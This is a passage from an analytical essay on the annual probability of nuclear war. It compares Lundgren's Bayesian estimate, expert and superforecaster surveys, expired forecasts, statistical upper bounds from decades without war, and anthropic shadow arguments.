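| 0.01% per incident | 0.008% | 99% |
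| 0.1% per incident | 0.08% | 94% |
| 1% per incident | 0.8% | 55% |
| 10% per incident | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| 20% for the Cuban missile crisis, 0.1% for each other incident | 0.4% | 76% |

The same list supports a yearly risk of 0.008% or 0.8%, depending on the assumed chance that each incident would have started a war, which the list doesn't give. Alan Phillips, an anti-nuclear campaigner who compiled a well-known list of 20 mishaps, guessed that each might have had a 1% or even a 10% chance. The 10% guess is hard to believe for a list this long, because it implies that another nuclear war would almost certainly have happened by now. The other assumptions are all compatible with there having been no such war.

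In the last row, the Cuban missile crisis accounts for nearly four-fifths of the risk, although it makes up only five of the 59 entries. Adding another dozen minor incidents would barely change the result. Giving every incident the same chance is also doubtful in principle. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) points out that scholars tend to treat nuclear crises as if they all worked the same way, but disagree about how they work.

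### Lundgren's estimate

Lundgren estimated probabilities for the close calls. For crises, he averaged Kennedy's and Bundy's odds to get 21%. He assumed that war would require a major military provocation, such as an invasion of Cuba, and that half of such provocations would lead to nuclear war. Because no provocation on that scale occurred, he lowered the estimate to 11.5%. He then counted all the other Cold War crises together as one more Cuban missile crisis. Because those had also passed peacefully, his final estimate was 7.5% for each of the two, or 14.3% combined.

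For mishaps, he started from Phillips's list and doubled it to allow for unknown Soviet cases. He weighted each mishap by how easily someone could mistake it for an attack, with a missile warning counting five times as much as an ordinary mishap in a crisis. The total came to 100 units, and he counted one actual mistake, the Petrov incident. Starting from a prior that corresponds to half a mistake in five units, he got

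(0.5 + 1) / (5 + 100) = 1.4% per unit

Lundgren then multiplied by his own estimates of the chance that a mistake would lead to war, which ranged from 10% for an ordinary mishap in calm times to 76% for the 1979 alarm and Able Archer. This gave a 35% chance of nuclear war through mishaps during the 44 years of the Cold War. Including the crises raises it to 44%, or 1.3% a year. His headline figure of 61% also includes a conventional world war turning nuclear, and allows for the possibility of more crises and false alarms than actually occurred. He assigns all of this risk to the Cold War, which makes it 2.1% a year.

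Lundgren's estimate depends heavily on the assumed chances of escalation. When he halved or doubled all seven main inputs for crises and mishaps, the 44% became 7% or 91%, equivalent to 0.2% or 5.4% a year. He regards his central figure as the best available, but it is no more reliable than his guesses about what leaders would have done.

Lundgren's treatment of Petrov is the weakest part of his analysis. He defines a mistake as an error that nobody corrects before leaders have to decide whether to retaliate. Petrov corrected the error in time, so by that definition the incident shouldn't count. Lundgren counts it anyway, arguing that Soviet procedures had failed and only Petrov's unexpected decision made up for the failure. Without the incident, the chance of war through mishaps drops from 35% to 15%, and the combined risk from crises and mishaps falls to about 0.7% a year.

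Able Archer could instead raise the estimate. Lundgren treats it as three missile warnings that nobody mistook for an attack, which makes the system look slightly more reliable. If new documents showed that Soviet leaders believed an attack was under way, it would count as a mistake, and the chance of a mistake per unit would be about 2.4%, compared with 1.4% in his main estimate and 0.5% if neither incident counts.

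## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Surveys and forecasting tournaments collect guesses from many people, whereas Lundgren made his alone. Converted to yearly rates, the answers range from about 0.01% to more than 2%, and much of that spread comes from differences between the questions.

### Early official figures

Insurers and civil defence planners wanted estimates of the yearly probability of war long before anyone ran a forecasting tournament. Insurers need such an estimate to set premiums for war damage, a problem the RAND economist Jack Hirshleifer addressed in *War Damage Insurance*, first published in 1953. His estimate was 10% a year, according to *War likelihood estimates (USG and insurance)* (2022), a list of public estimates by a writer who signs as ajj.

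Later official figures were lower. ajj reports that in 1970 the median estimate was 0.5% a year among the Joint Chiefs of Staff and 1% in the Office of Civil Defense, with averages twice as high. By 1983, the year of the Petrov false alarm and Able Archer, the Federal Emergency Management Agency was using one in 1,000 or less, a hundredfold drop from Hirshleifer's figure. In 2018 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, estimated a one in 910 chance per year of a war that would devastate every principal city in the United States, Russia and China. Lloyd's doesn't insure against a third world war, so it had no financial stake in the accuracy of this estimate.

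### What the surveys asked

Asking for a number at least avoids the confusion that words cause. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, the Joint Chiefs put the chance of success at 30% but told President Kennedy it was "a fair chance", and he reportedly took that to mean the odds were good.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) revisits surveys of experts and interested non-experts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock conducted in 1988 and 1997. In the 1997 survey, 11 nuclear experts gave a median 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, excluding warning shots. The median among 23 non-experts was 30%.

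The most cited survey is *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), by Richard Lugar, an American senator who wanted more spending on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He wrote to 132 specialists and got 85 replies. He asked for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world". The median was 10% for the next five years and 20% for the next ten, but answers to both questions ranged from 0% to 100%. Of those who replied, 79% thought terrorists were a more likely source of such an attack than a government.

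Lugar had picked people whose opinions he valued and warned that the survey was not a scientific poll. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, found that most documents citing the survey ignored the warning. CBS News reported the averages, 16.4% and 29.2%, as the experts' estimates. Those averages are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers.

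Later surveys added "superforecasters", people who did best in forecasting tournaments with hundreds of questions about world events, or who have shown equal skill since. In 2018 the company Good Judgment asked its superforecasters how likely it was that a state would kill at least one person in a nuclear attack before 2021, and they gave it 1%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked its 169 participants, among other questions, whether nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity.

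The largest study so far is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, in which Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. The typical participant spent nine hours on it. Experts gave a median 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, compared with 1% for superforecasters and 10% for a sample of the American public.

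Newer studies cover narrower questions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study that compared skilled forecasters' and experts' forecasts of nuclear use and the escalation that might follow. Open Nuclear Network's 2026 forecast covers only the United States and China.

### Converting the answers to yearly rates

If someone gives a probability P for a period of n years, the constant yearly risk that would produce it is

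p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

| Survey | Outcome | Period | Answer | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar, 2005 | Any nuclear attack, including terrorism | 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| Tetlock, 1997, experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat | 50 years | 29% | 0.7% |
| Good Judgment, 2018 | Attack by a state that kills at least one person | About 2.5 years | 1% | 0.4% |
| Global Catastrophic Risk survey, 2008 | Nuclear wars kill 1 million | To 2100 | 30% | 0.39% |
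| Same survey | Nuclear wars kill 1 billion | To 2100 | 10% | 0.12% |
| Same survey | Nuclear wars cause human extinction | To 2100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024, experts | 10 million deaths | About 20 years | 5% | 0.25% |
| Same study, superforecasters | 10 million deaths | About 20 years | 1% | 0.05% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022, experts | A tenth of humanity dies | To 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
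| Same tournament, superforecasters | A tenth of humanity dies | To 2100 | 4% | 0.05% |

Estimates of yearly risk depend heavily on which outcome the question asks about. In the three rows from 2008, the same people answered for the same period, but their yearly rates differ by a factor of about 35. Lugar's 2.2% and the tournament experts' 0.11% also cover different outcomes. A single terrorist bomb would count for Lugar but would kill far less than a tenth of humanity, the tournament's threshold. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that Lugar's panel was 20 times as pessimistic. Taking 21% of Lugar's figure wouldn't remove the terrorism from it, because 21% is the share of respondents who thought a government was the more likely attacker, not the share of the risk.

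Luisa Rodriguez combined the older figures in Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019) to get an annual probability of 1.1% for nuclear war and 0.38% for nuclear war between the United States and Russia. The 1.1% matches the average of four numbers in the article: 1.4% (one wartime use in 74 years), Lugar's 2.21%, Good Judgment's 0.40% and the 0.39% for a million deaths. These numbers describe different events, so their average is not the probability of any single event. The 0.38% matches the average of 0.9%, 0.24% and 0.01%. The 0.9% is the median from Barrett and colleagues' model of false alarms, and without it the average would be about 0.13%. Rodriguez warns that the results are "deceptively precise".

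Authors also report different figures from the same survey or forecast. In 2015 the Project for the Study of the 21st Century, a think tank, polled 50 national security experts. Williams and colleagues report a median of 5% over 25 years, or 0.2% a year, for a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War. Their table of earlier surveys, however, lists 6.8% by 2030, or 0.45% a year. Rodriguez cites the same poll for a 4.72% chance of an American–Russian nuclear exchange in 20 years. *Time to Nuclear Armageddon* (Graves, 2019) lists Good Judgment's forecast as 0.7% a year, while Rodriguez recalculated it from the raw data as 0.40%.

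None of these surveys includes a question about full-scale nuclear war. The closest question is about 10 million deaths, which a war between India and Pakistan might also cause, so the yearly rate for full-scale war should be no higher than the experts' 0.25% or the superforecasters' 0.05%. Both are below a third of a percent, the bottom of Hellman's range. Over 80 years they compound to 18% and 4%, compared with 55% at his central figure. That is still a serious risk, but neither group's forecasts support the claim that a child born today will probably see such a war.

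### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

The other groups' answers cast doubt on the idea that the fivefold gap exists because experts know about dangers that generalists miss. The public gave a higher figure than the experts, and Tetlock's non-experts gave almost the same figure as his nuclear specialists. Practice may matter more than knowledge. People who rarely work with small probabilities seldom give estimates below a few percent, whereas superforecasters have learned from hundreds of scored questions that dramatic events usually don't happen by the deadline. Experts may also have been worried about nuclear war before they began studying it, since worry is a common reason for choosing the field.

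The two groups disagree about how often crises begin, but much of their disagreement is about whether leaders would stop short of a large nuclear exchange. Experts gave a median 5% chance of violent conflict between Russia and NATO, and superforecasters gave 1.8%. The typical participant thought such a conflict would triple the risk of catastrophe. Tripling each group's own starting figure gives 15% for the experts and 3% for the superforecasters. Even with Russian and NATO forces already fighting, the experts' estimate would be five times the superforecasters', the same ratio as before.

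The superforecasters' record is a good reason to listen to them, but it comes from a different kind of question. Graves describes tournaments with horizons of one to three years, in which the best forecasters did 30% better than intelligence analysts who had classified information. Tournaments often score answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance of something is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%, the expected penalty is

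(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081

A hundred tenfold errors on very rare events would hurt a forecaster's score less than a single 10% forecast of something that then fails to happen. A forecaster can therefore reach the top of the rankings with estimates that are ten times too high or too low for every very rare event. Accuracy at these low probabilities matters for nuclear war, because a yearly risk of 0.05% and one of 0.5% have very different consequences over a lifetime.

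### Round numbers

In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras notes that personal estimates of nuclear risk tend to be either 1% or 50%. He takes this as a sign that intuition is too coarse for the task. The ten-year answers in Lugar's survey have an odd peak between 50% and 59%. On his question about a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, more than 30% of the answers fell between 50% and 60%. Some of those respondents probably meant that they had no idea.

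Forecasters can use 1% to mean "very unlikely" whatever the period, which makes the yearly rates less trustworthy. Superforecasters gave 1% for an attack within two and a half years (0.4% a year) and 1% for a catastrophe within about 20 years (0.05% a year). Tournament experts gave 1% for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030 (0.11% a year). The yearly rates could differ because the outcomes do, but they would also differ this way if each group had just given the smallest number it was comfortable with.

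Participants seem to adjust their estimates for the length of the period when asked about several dates at once. The tournament's experts gave probabilities of 1% by 2030, 3.4% by 2050 and 8% by 2100, which all work out to 0.11% or 0.12% a year. In effect, they assumed a constant annual risk, perhaps because scaling up the first answer was the easiest way to get the other two.

### Forecasts that have run out

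The deadlines for many of these forecasts have passed, and none of the attacks or wars they covered happened. The table includes several individual estimates that Scouras collected.

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| William Perry, 2004: terrorists detonate a nuclear bomb within ten years | 50% | 0.25 |
| Matthew Bunn, 2007: the same | 29% | 0.08 |
| Lugar's median, 2005: nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 0.04 |
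| Lugar's median, 2005: nuclear attack within five years | 10% | 0.01 |
| David Albright, 2005: terrorists detonate a nuclear bomb within ten years | Under 1% | Under 0.0001 |
| Good Judgment, 2018: deadly attack by a state before 2021 | 1% | 0.0001 |
| *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, 2022: full-scale nuclear war begins that year | 0.35% | 0.00001 |

Lower scores are better, so the most optimistic forecasts score best, as they always will when nothing happens. A forecaster who always said 0% would have a perfect score until the first explosion. Without an explosion, only a forecast of 100% is proven wrong, and four of Lugar's respondents gave that forecast for the ten-year question.

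The remaining forecasts can be compared by the probability each implied of ten years without a terrorist nuclear bomb. Albright's implied at least 99% and Perry's 50%, so the absence of a bomb over that decade favours Albright by about two to one. A reader who trusted them equally in 2004 should now shift modestly, to about 66% for Albright's view and 34% for Perry's.

People easily read too much into a non-event. In December 2009, the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for Lugar's five-year estimates to be valid. But his panel's median five-year estimate for a dirty bomb attack was 25%, and if that estimate was sound, there was still a 75% chance of no attack. The ten-year estimates for all four types of attack give a slightly harder test. The medians were 20% for a nuclear attack, 20% for a biological one, 15% for a chemical one and 40% for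 a dirty bomb. Booker and colleagues report that none of these attacks had occurred. If the four risks were independent, the medians implied a 33% chance of that, so the outcome does little to discredit the panel.

High forecasts are easier to test. When Garwin gave a 20% chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year, Arms Control Wonk (2007) objected that the true figure was about a tenth of that. Garwin's forecast covered only one year, but if the chance had been 20% every year, the chance of reaching 2017 without an explosion would have been 11%, compared with 82% at 2% a year. Ten years without an explosion therefore favour the lower figure by nearly eight to one.

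Lugar's panel did much worse when he asked how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons. The median forecast was four within ten years and six within 20, but at most one country did, North Korea, which held its first test in 2006. Only eight of 77 respondents had expected fewer than two in the first decade, and only three of 63 had expected so few in 20 years. This count is better evidence of excessive pessimism than the absence of attacks, and a reason to lower the panel's other figures somewhat. It isn't conclusive, because the respondents' warnings may have helped to prevent the spread they predicted.

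The 2045 deadline will settle the dispute between experts and superforecasters only if the catastrophe happens. If it doesn't, the odds that the superforecasters are right will rise by only about 4% (0.99/0.95). The intermediate questions will be more informative. The median expert in Williams and colleagues' study gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would double the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 10%. Those answers put half of the expert's total risk (25% × 10% = 2.5%) in futures where China invades. If 2030 passes without an invasion, the same expert should cut the forecast to about 3.3%.

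## What decades without nuclear war can show

An estimate of yearly risk can be tested every year, unlike a forecast with a deadline, which can be tested only once. The major nuclear powers have now gone about 70 years without a full-scale war. If the risk were 10% a year, such a war would almost certainly have happened by now, so this record is strong evidence against a risk that high. It is only weak evidence against a risk of 1% a year, because at that level there would still be about a 50% chance of going 70 years without one.

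### Where to start counting

The count should begin when a full-scale nuclear war became possible. Until 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons. Graves counts from the first Soviet test that year, but for some time afterwards the Soviet Union had few bombs and hardly any way of delivering them to North America. In 1955 it tested its first two-stage hydrogen bomb, and it was introducing bombers that could reach the United States. 1955 is therefore a reasonable first year, which gives 71 complete years through the end of 2025.

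The choice of starting year makes little difference. Counting from the first Soviet test gives 76 years without nuclear war, and counting from about 1960, as Hellman does, gives 66. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding war would be 47% over 76 years and 52% over 66. For nuclear use of any kind, the count can start after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, which gives 80 years without use.

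### How likely 71 quiet years were

If the yearly risk is constant at p, the chance of 71 years without a nuclear war is (1 − p)^71. The last column shows the ratio between this chance at each rate and the chance at 0.1% a year.

| Constant yearly risk | Chance of 71 quiet years | Odds in favour of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06% | 1,650 to 1 |
| 7% | 0.6% | 161 to 1 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 36 to 1 |
| 3% | 11.5% | 8 to 1 |
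| 2% | 23.8% | 4 to 1 |
| 1% | 49.0% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 0.5% | 70.1% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 93.1% | – |

Someone who in 1955 considered a 10% and a 0.1% annual risk of nuclear war equally likely should by now have almost ruled out 10%. Someone who considered 1% and 0.1% equally likely should now favour 0.1% by only about two to one. Steward (2017), in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, a paper for the US Air War College, concluded that existing data can't distinguish a war expected once in 100 years from one expected once in 10,000. That is nearly right, because the decades without nuclear war favour the lower rate by only two to one. A single toss of heads is equally strong evidence that a coin is two-headed rather than fair.

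Statisticians often set an upper limit at the rate that would have given the observed record only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^71 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/71) = 4.1%

A quick approximation of the limit is 3 divided by the number of years without nuclear war, which gives 4.2% here. The 4.1% limit means that at any higher constant annual rate, this many years without nuclear war would have been less than 5% likely. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 4.1%, because that probability also depends on how plausible each rate was before considering the record. There is no matching lower limit, because a risk of zero fits the record best.

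The limit isn't very reassuring, because a 4.1% annual risk compounds to 97% over 80 years. It will fall only slowly as more years pass without nuclear war. Reaching 1% will take 298 such years in total, or until the end of 2252, and reaching 0.1% will take about 3,000. The limit applies to the average risk over the whole period, so the risk in a particular year could have been much higher.

Graves uses the same reasoning against the top of the range from Barrett and colleagues' model of false alarms, which is 7% a year. He calls that figure "clearly not plausible" as a constant risk, because it would have meant a 99% chance of war between 1949 and 2019. This objection does not apply to the model's median of 0.9% a year.

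### Hellman's order-of-magnitude argument

Hellman showed the National Academies committee an order-of-magnitude method for estimating the annual risk of nuclear war. It rules out 10% as too high and 0.1% as too low, which leaves 1% as the nearest power of ten.

He rejects an annual risk of 10% because it would make so many years without nuclear war very unlikely. In 2020 he put the chance of 60 years without nuclear war at that risk at less than one in 500, and in 2022 at one in 400. Both figures are small enough to support his argument, and they differ because they come from different formulas. Compounding 10% a year gives 0.9^60, or one in 556, while a Poisson process with six expected wars gives e^(−6), or one in 403.

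Hellman's one reservation is that 10% might need another look if McNamara was right that the world has been lucky. But McNamara could be right at a much lower annual risk. At 3% a year, the chance of 71 years without nuclear war was about one in nine, which would already count as good luck, compared with about one in 1,800 at 10%.

Decades without nuclear war can't rule out an annual risk of 0.1%, because at that rate there was a 93% chance of no war over the period. Hellman bases his estimate on crises instead. The world had one crisis as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis in about 60 years, so he would expect 10 to 20 of them in 1,000 years. He gives each a better than 10% chance of ending in full-scale war, and he thinks it imprudent to expect to survive them all. He uses the 1,000 years only to estimate the risk today, so he considers it irrelevant that the world will change a great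 deal in that time.

His numbers support less than he claims. Ten crises in 1,000 years, each with a 10% chance of war, give one expected war, or 0.1% a year, which is the figure he wants to rule out. The next table uses his rate of one crisis every 60 years and varies the chance of war in each crisis.

| Chance that a crisis ends in full-scale war | Yearly risk from such crises |
|---|---|
| 1% (Bundy's odds) | 0.02% |
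| 10% | 0.17% |
| 20% | 0.33% |
| 42% (middle of Kennedy's range) | 0.7% |
| 60% | 1% |

Hellman probably puts the risk of war per crisis above 10%, since he writes that humanity would not have much chance of surviving ten such crises. The chance of surviving all ten is 35% if each carries a 10% risk of war, and 11% if each carries a 20% risk. A 20% risk per crisis would give a yearly risk of 0.33%, the bottom of his range. A yearly risk of 1% would require either a 60% risk per crisis or a large contribution from other causes, such as false alarms in calm periods.

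There have been too few nuclear crises to narrow down the risk. Steward counts three in which nuclear war was a credible threat: the Cuban missile crisis, the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the Kargil War between India and Pakistan in 1999. If each had a 10% chance of becoming a nuclear war, there was a 73% chance that none would. At 20% each, the chance was still 51%. Three peaceful outcomes give a 95% upper limit of 63% on the chance of nuclear war per crisis, so they are compatible with almost any opinion about the danger in 1962.

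Graves reaches a yearly figure similar to Hellman's using two incidents, the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet false alarm of 1983. He counts from the first, in 1962, which leaves one incident in 57 years. He assumes such an incident has a 30–60% chance of leading to nuclear war, with an average of 44%. Multiplying the yearly rate of incidents by that average gives about 0.8% a year, or 27% over 40 years, although Graves reports only 11% for that period. The result again depends mostly on a judgement about what leaders would have done.

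Many people share Hellman's judgement. Over ten years he informally polled about 1,000 people, and he reports that the vast majority found 10% too high and 0.1% too low. William Perry, the former defence secretary, told him in 2021 that he agreed with the 1% estimate. But people who hear two extremes tend to settle in the middle, so the poll is weak evidence. The superforecasters in Williams and colleagues' study hadn't heard Hellman's extremes. Their estimate for a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people was equivalent to 0.05% a year, half the figure that most of Hellman's respondents considered too low.

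Hellman's fallback argument doesn't require ruling out an annual risk as low as 0.1%. Even at that rate, he points out, the risk over the next century would be almost 10%, which he considers unacceptably high.

### When the rate is unknown

Lundgren calls classical statistics "woefully inadequate" when there are so few data, and instead uses Bayesian methods, which start from a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible rate seems before the evidence is considered. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* accepts Bayesian methods for adjusting one's own estimates, but objects that nobody can judge between different people's estimates. The objection holds for a dispute between 1% and 0.1%, but is too strong for one between 10% and 1%. The decades without nuclear war are nearly 870 times as likely at 1% as at 10%, which is enough to outweigh most initial disagreements.

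A prior over the yearly risk also changes how that risk compounds over future years. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance of nuclear war next year because they think the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero. The chance of 100 years without nuclear war is 13% if the yearly risk is 2% and 100% if it is zero, for an average of 57%. A known yearly risk of 1% would give only 37%.

The two methods give the same risk for next year but different risks for the century, because the uncertain forecaster would learn from quiet years. After 50 of them, the forecaster should give the 2% case only a 27% chance and put the risk for the following year at about 0.5%. Someone who treats 1% as a known rate would still say 1% after a million quiet years. Hardly anyone who says "1%" is that sure of it, so it is usually a mistake to compound today's estimate as if it were known.

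A more realistic prior covers every possible rate. A convenient choice is the exponential distribution, the simplest member of a family called gamma distributions. With a mean of 1% a year, the weight it gives to a hazard rate h is 100e^(−100h), and 90% of the total weight lies between 0.05% and 3%. The chance of surviving n years is the average of e^(−hn) over all these rates:

∫ e^(−hn) × 100e^(−100h) dh = 100 / (100 + n)

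| Period | Risk of war at a known 1% | Risk of war at an uncertain rate with a mean of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 50 years | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| 100 years | 63.4% | 50.0% |
| 500 years | 99.3% | 83.3% |

Uncertainty about the annual rate lowers the long-run risk of nuclear war, because an increase in the rate adds less to that risk than an equal decrease removes. Over a century, raising the annual rate from 1% to 2% adds 23 percentage points to the risk of war, while lowering it from 1% to zero removes 63.

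After T years without nuclear war, Bayes's theorem turns this prior into another exponential distribution with a mean of 1/(100 + T). Someone who started in 1955 with a mean of 1% would now have a mean of 1/171, or about 0.6%. They would put the chance of no nuclear war in the next 100 years at 171/271, or about 63%.

Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, gets a similar result with a different broad prior, in which 62 quiet years lower the estimate from 1% to 0.64%. With a narrow prior, the same years lower it only to 0.986%. The gamma family has a number a, called the shape, that measures this kind of confidence. If the mean starts at 1%, then after 71 quiet years it is

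a / (100a + 71)

This comes to 0.4% when a is 0.5, 0.6% when a is 1 (the exponential case) and 0.93% when a is 10. Dynomight argues that people who disagree about whether years without nuclear war should change the estimate actually disagree about how confident the original estimate should have been. Because the politics that might lead to nuclear war are so complicated, a broad prior is much easier to defend than a narrow one.

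Forecasters should count the years without nuclear war only once. Hellman has already used them to rule out an annual risk of 10%, so it would be wrong to cut his 1% estimate to 0.6% on the same evidence. If someone's beliefs about the annual risk now follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1%, their mean in 1955 must have been about 3.4%. That person should expect a 50% risk over the next century, not the 63% that a fixed annual risk of 1% would give.

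Uncertainty about the yearly rate also affects the rates derived from long-range surveys. The 29% that Tetlock's nuclear experts gave for 50 years converts to a constant 0.7% a year. For an expert whose beliefs about the yearly rate follow an exponential distribution, the same 29% implies an estimate of 0.8% at the start, which falls as years pass without nuclear war.

This learning lowers the forecaster's estimate, but the danger itself stays the same, whatever it is. With the exponential prior, war is still certain to happen eventually, because the chance of no war for n years, 100/(100 + n), shrinks towards zero as n grows. It shrinks slowly, though, and is still 9% after 1,000 years.

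### Whether survivors can trust the record

Some people doubt that decades without nuclear war are evidence at all, because a war that killed everyone would have left nobody to count the years. This distortion, in which only survivors can look back at the record, is called a selection effect. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* describes and rejects the Cold War version of the argument, which says that nuclear war could have wiped out humanity in the 1960s in 99% of possible worlds and we would still have been born in one of the others.

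Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this worry about cosmic disasters in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave a more general version and the name by which it is now known. They were mainly interested in natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. If P is the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q is the chance that humanity would survive it, then the chance that people alive now have one in their past is

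PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Dividing P by this gives the factor by which they would underestimate the danger:

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

The factor is 1 if humanity is sure to survive. It is 5.5 if P is 50% and Q is 10%, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in the historical record as a guide to events that would certainly cause extinction.

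Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the formula but rejects the conclusion. It is true that people who have survived will tend to find unusually few catastrophes in their past. But long survival is also evidence that catastrophes are rare, and the two effects cancel. Suppose each of n periods has a chance p of a catastrophe, and humanity has survived all k that happened. The chance of that history is

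(number of ways to arrange k catastrophes in n periods) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) × Q^k

Q^k doesn't contain p, so it doesn't affect which values of p fit the record best. If there were no catastrophes, k is 0 and the expression reduces to (1 − p)^n. The table of quiet years uses this formula, which is the same whether or not anyone could have survived a war.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth from a safe distance. She could have found a dead planet, so she learns something when she finds a living one. A person on Earth with the same historical records has the same evidence about how often catastrophes happen, and should reach the same estimate.

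The essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* tests the idea with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random, one that fires 999 times out of 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. After surviving the first round, the player must play again with either gun. If surviving were no evidence about which gun the player had picked, the player would have no reason to keep it. But players who plan to keep their gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while players who plan to switch have about a 0.1% chance, because they must use the dangerous gun once. A commenter objected that the calculation should take survival as given, since nobody can observe their own death, but later withdrew the argument.

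Survivors can be misleading evidence if someone selected them because they survived. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who looks for 100-year-olds on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has died of a heart attack. This proves nothing about the diet, but it would be excellent evidence if the researcher had chosen the same people at random in their youth. The anthropic shadow argument treats humanity like the people selected at 100, although nobody searched through many planets to find one that had survived. Thomas acknowledges that part of his argument depends on a contested view about how people should reason from their own existence. But the roulette game gives a good practical reason to side with him, since people who ignore their own survival as evidence make worse decisions.

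The dispute matters less for nuclear war than for a disaster that would leave nobody alive. A commenter in *Nuclear war anthropics* points out that many nuclear wars would leave survivors, so if such wars were common, we would quite likely be living after one. Participants in the 2008 Global Catastrophic Risk survey thought nuclear wars were ten times as likely to kill a billion people as to cause extinction.

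Reed, in *Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology*, takes the opposite side and holds that selection effects do apply to wars that greatly reduce the population. Even if Reed is right, the effect is limited. Treat a person alive today as a random draw from everyone who might have been alive now, and let Q be the population after a war as a share of what it would otherwise have been. If S is the chance of 71 quiet years, then the chance that this person finds no war in the record is

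S / (S + (1 − S)Q)

Setting this to 5% gives a new upper limit for each value of Q.

| Population left after a war | 95% upper limit on the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 100% (no selection effect) | 4.1% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 7.1% |
| 1% | 10.1% |

Even if one fully accepts the anthropic shadow, a 10% annual risk of nuclear war remains implausible unless such a war would leave only about one person in 100 alive.

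The absence of limited nuclear wars also helps bound the risk of full-scale war. Hellman's Cuban calculation puts the share of first uses of a nuclear weapon that lead to full-scale war at no more than half. If that is right, limited uses are at least as likely as full-scale wars. People would survive a limited use to record it, but none has occurred in the 80 years since Nagasaki, which puts a 95% upper limit of 3.7% a year on the risk of limited use. The same limit then applies to full-scale war, even if such a war would leave no survivors.

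### The figures still standing

A long-run average risk above about 4% a year is now hard to defend. That includes the upper end of the false-alarm model's range and Hirshleifer's 10%, although 10% could have been right for 1953. Averages between 2% and 4% are less plausible than they were in 1955 but still possible. They include the top of Hellman's range and the 2.2% a year implied by Lugar's survey, which covers any nuclear attack.

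The decades without nuclear war don't rule out Hellman's central estimate of 1% a year or any of the lower estimates. Someone who in 1955 considered 1% and the superforecasters' 0.05% equally likely should now give the lower rate a 66% chance of being right. They should still expect a 21% chance of nuclear war in the next 80 years, mostly because the higher rate may be correct.

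## How the danger changed from period to period

An average risk of 1% a year since 1955 could mean that the danger stayed constant or that it started high and kept falling. The difference matters because eventual war is certain only if the yearly risks add up to infinity, and a lasting decline could keep the sum finite. Decades without war can't show which pattern is right, so the evidence has to come from the events and policies that made each period more or less dangerous.

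### The early arms race and Berlin

In the 1950s, both sides had good reason to feel the fear of surprise attack that Schelling described, because their bombers and bomber bases were vulnerable to a first strike. According to the National Academies, the Truman administration rejected a preventive war against the Soviet Union but kept the option of striking first if a Soviet attack seemed unavoidable.

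In Berlin, the danger was that soldiers on the spot could start a fight. American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie in October 1961, and Hellman points out that any of the tank commanders could have opened fire. According to a US Army history he quotes, tensions "nearly escalated to the point of war".

The fear of surprise attack eased during the 1960s as both countries put missiles on submarines. Submerged submarines are hard to find, so a country that was attacked would keep enough weapons to retaliate, and its enemy would gain much less by striking first. Both governments still know that most of the other's nuclear forces would survive an attack.

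### 1962 and détente

Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the total risk in the 66 years from 1955. That month was only 0.13% of the period, so his estimate makes it at least 80 times as dangerous as the average month. If the risk averaged 1% a year, the hazard over the 66 years would total about 0.66, and a tenth of that is equivalent to a 6% chance of full-scale war in that month. A 42% chance of war, the middle of Kennedy's range, would account for about four-fifths of that total.

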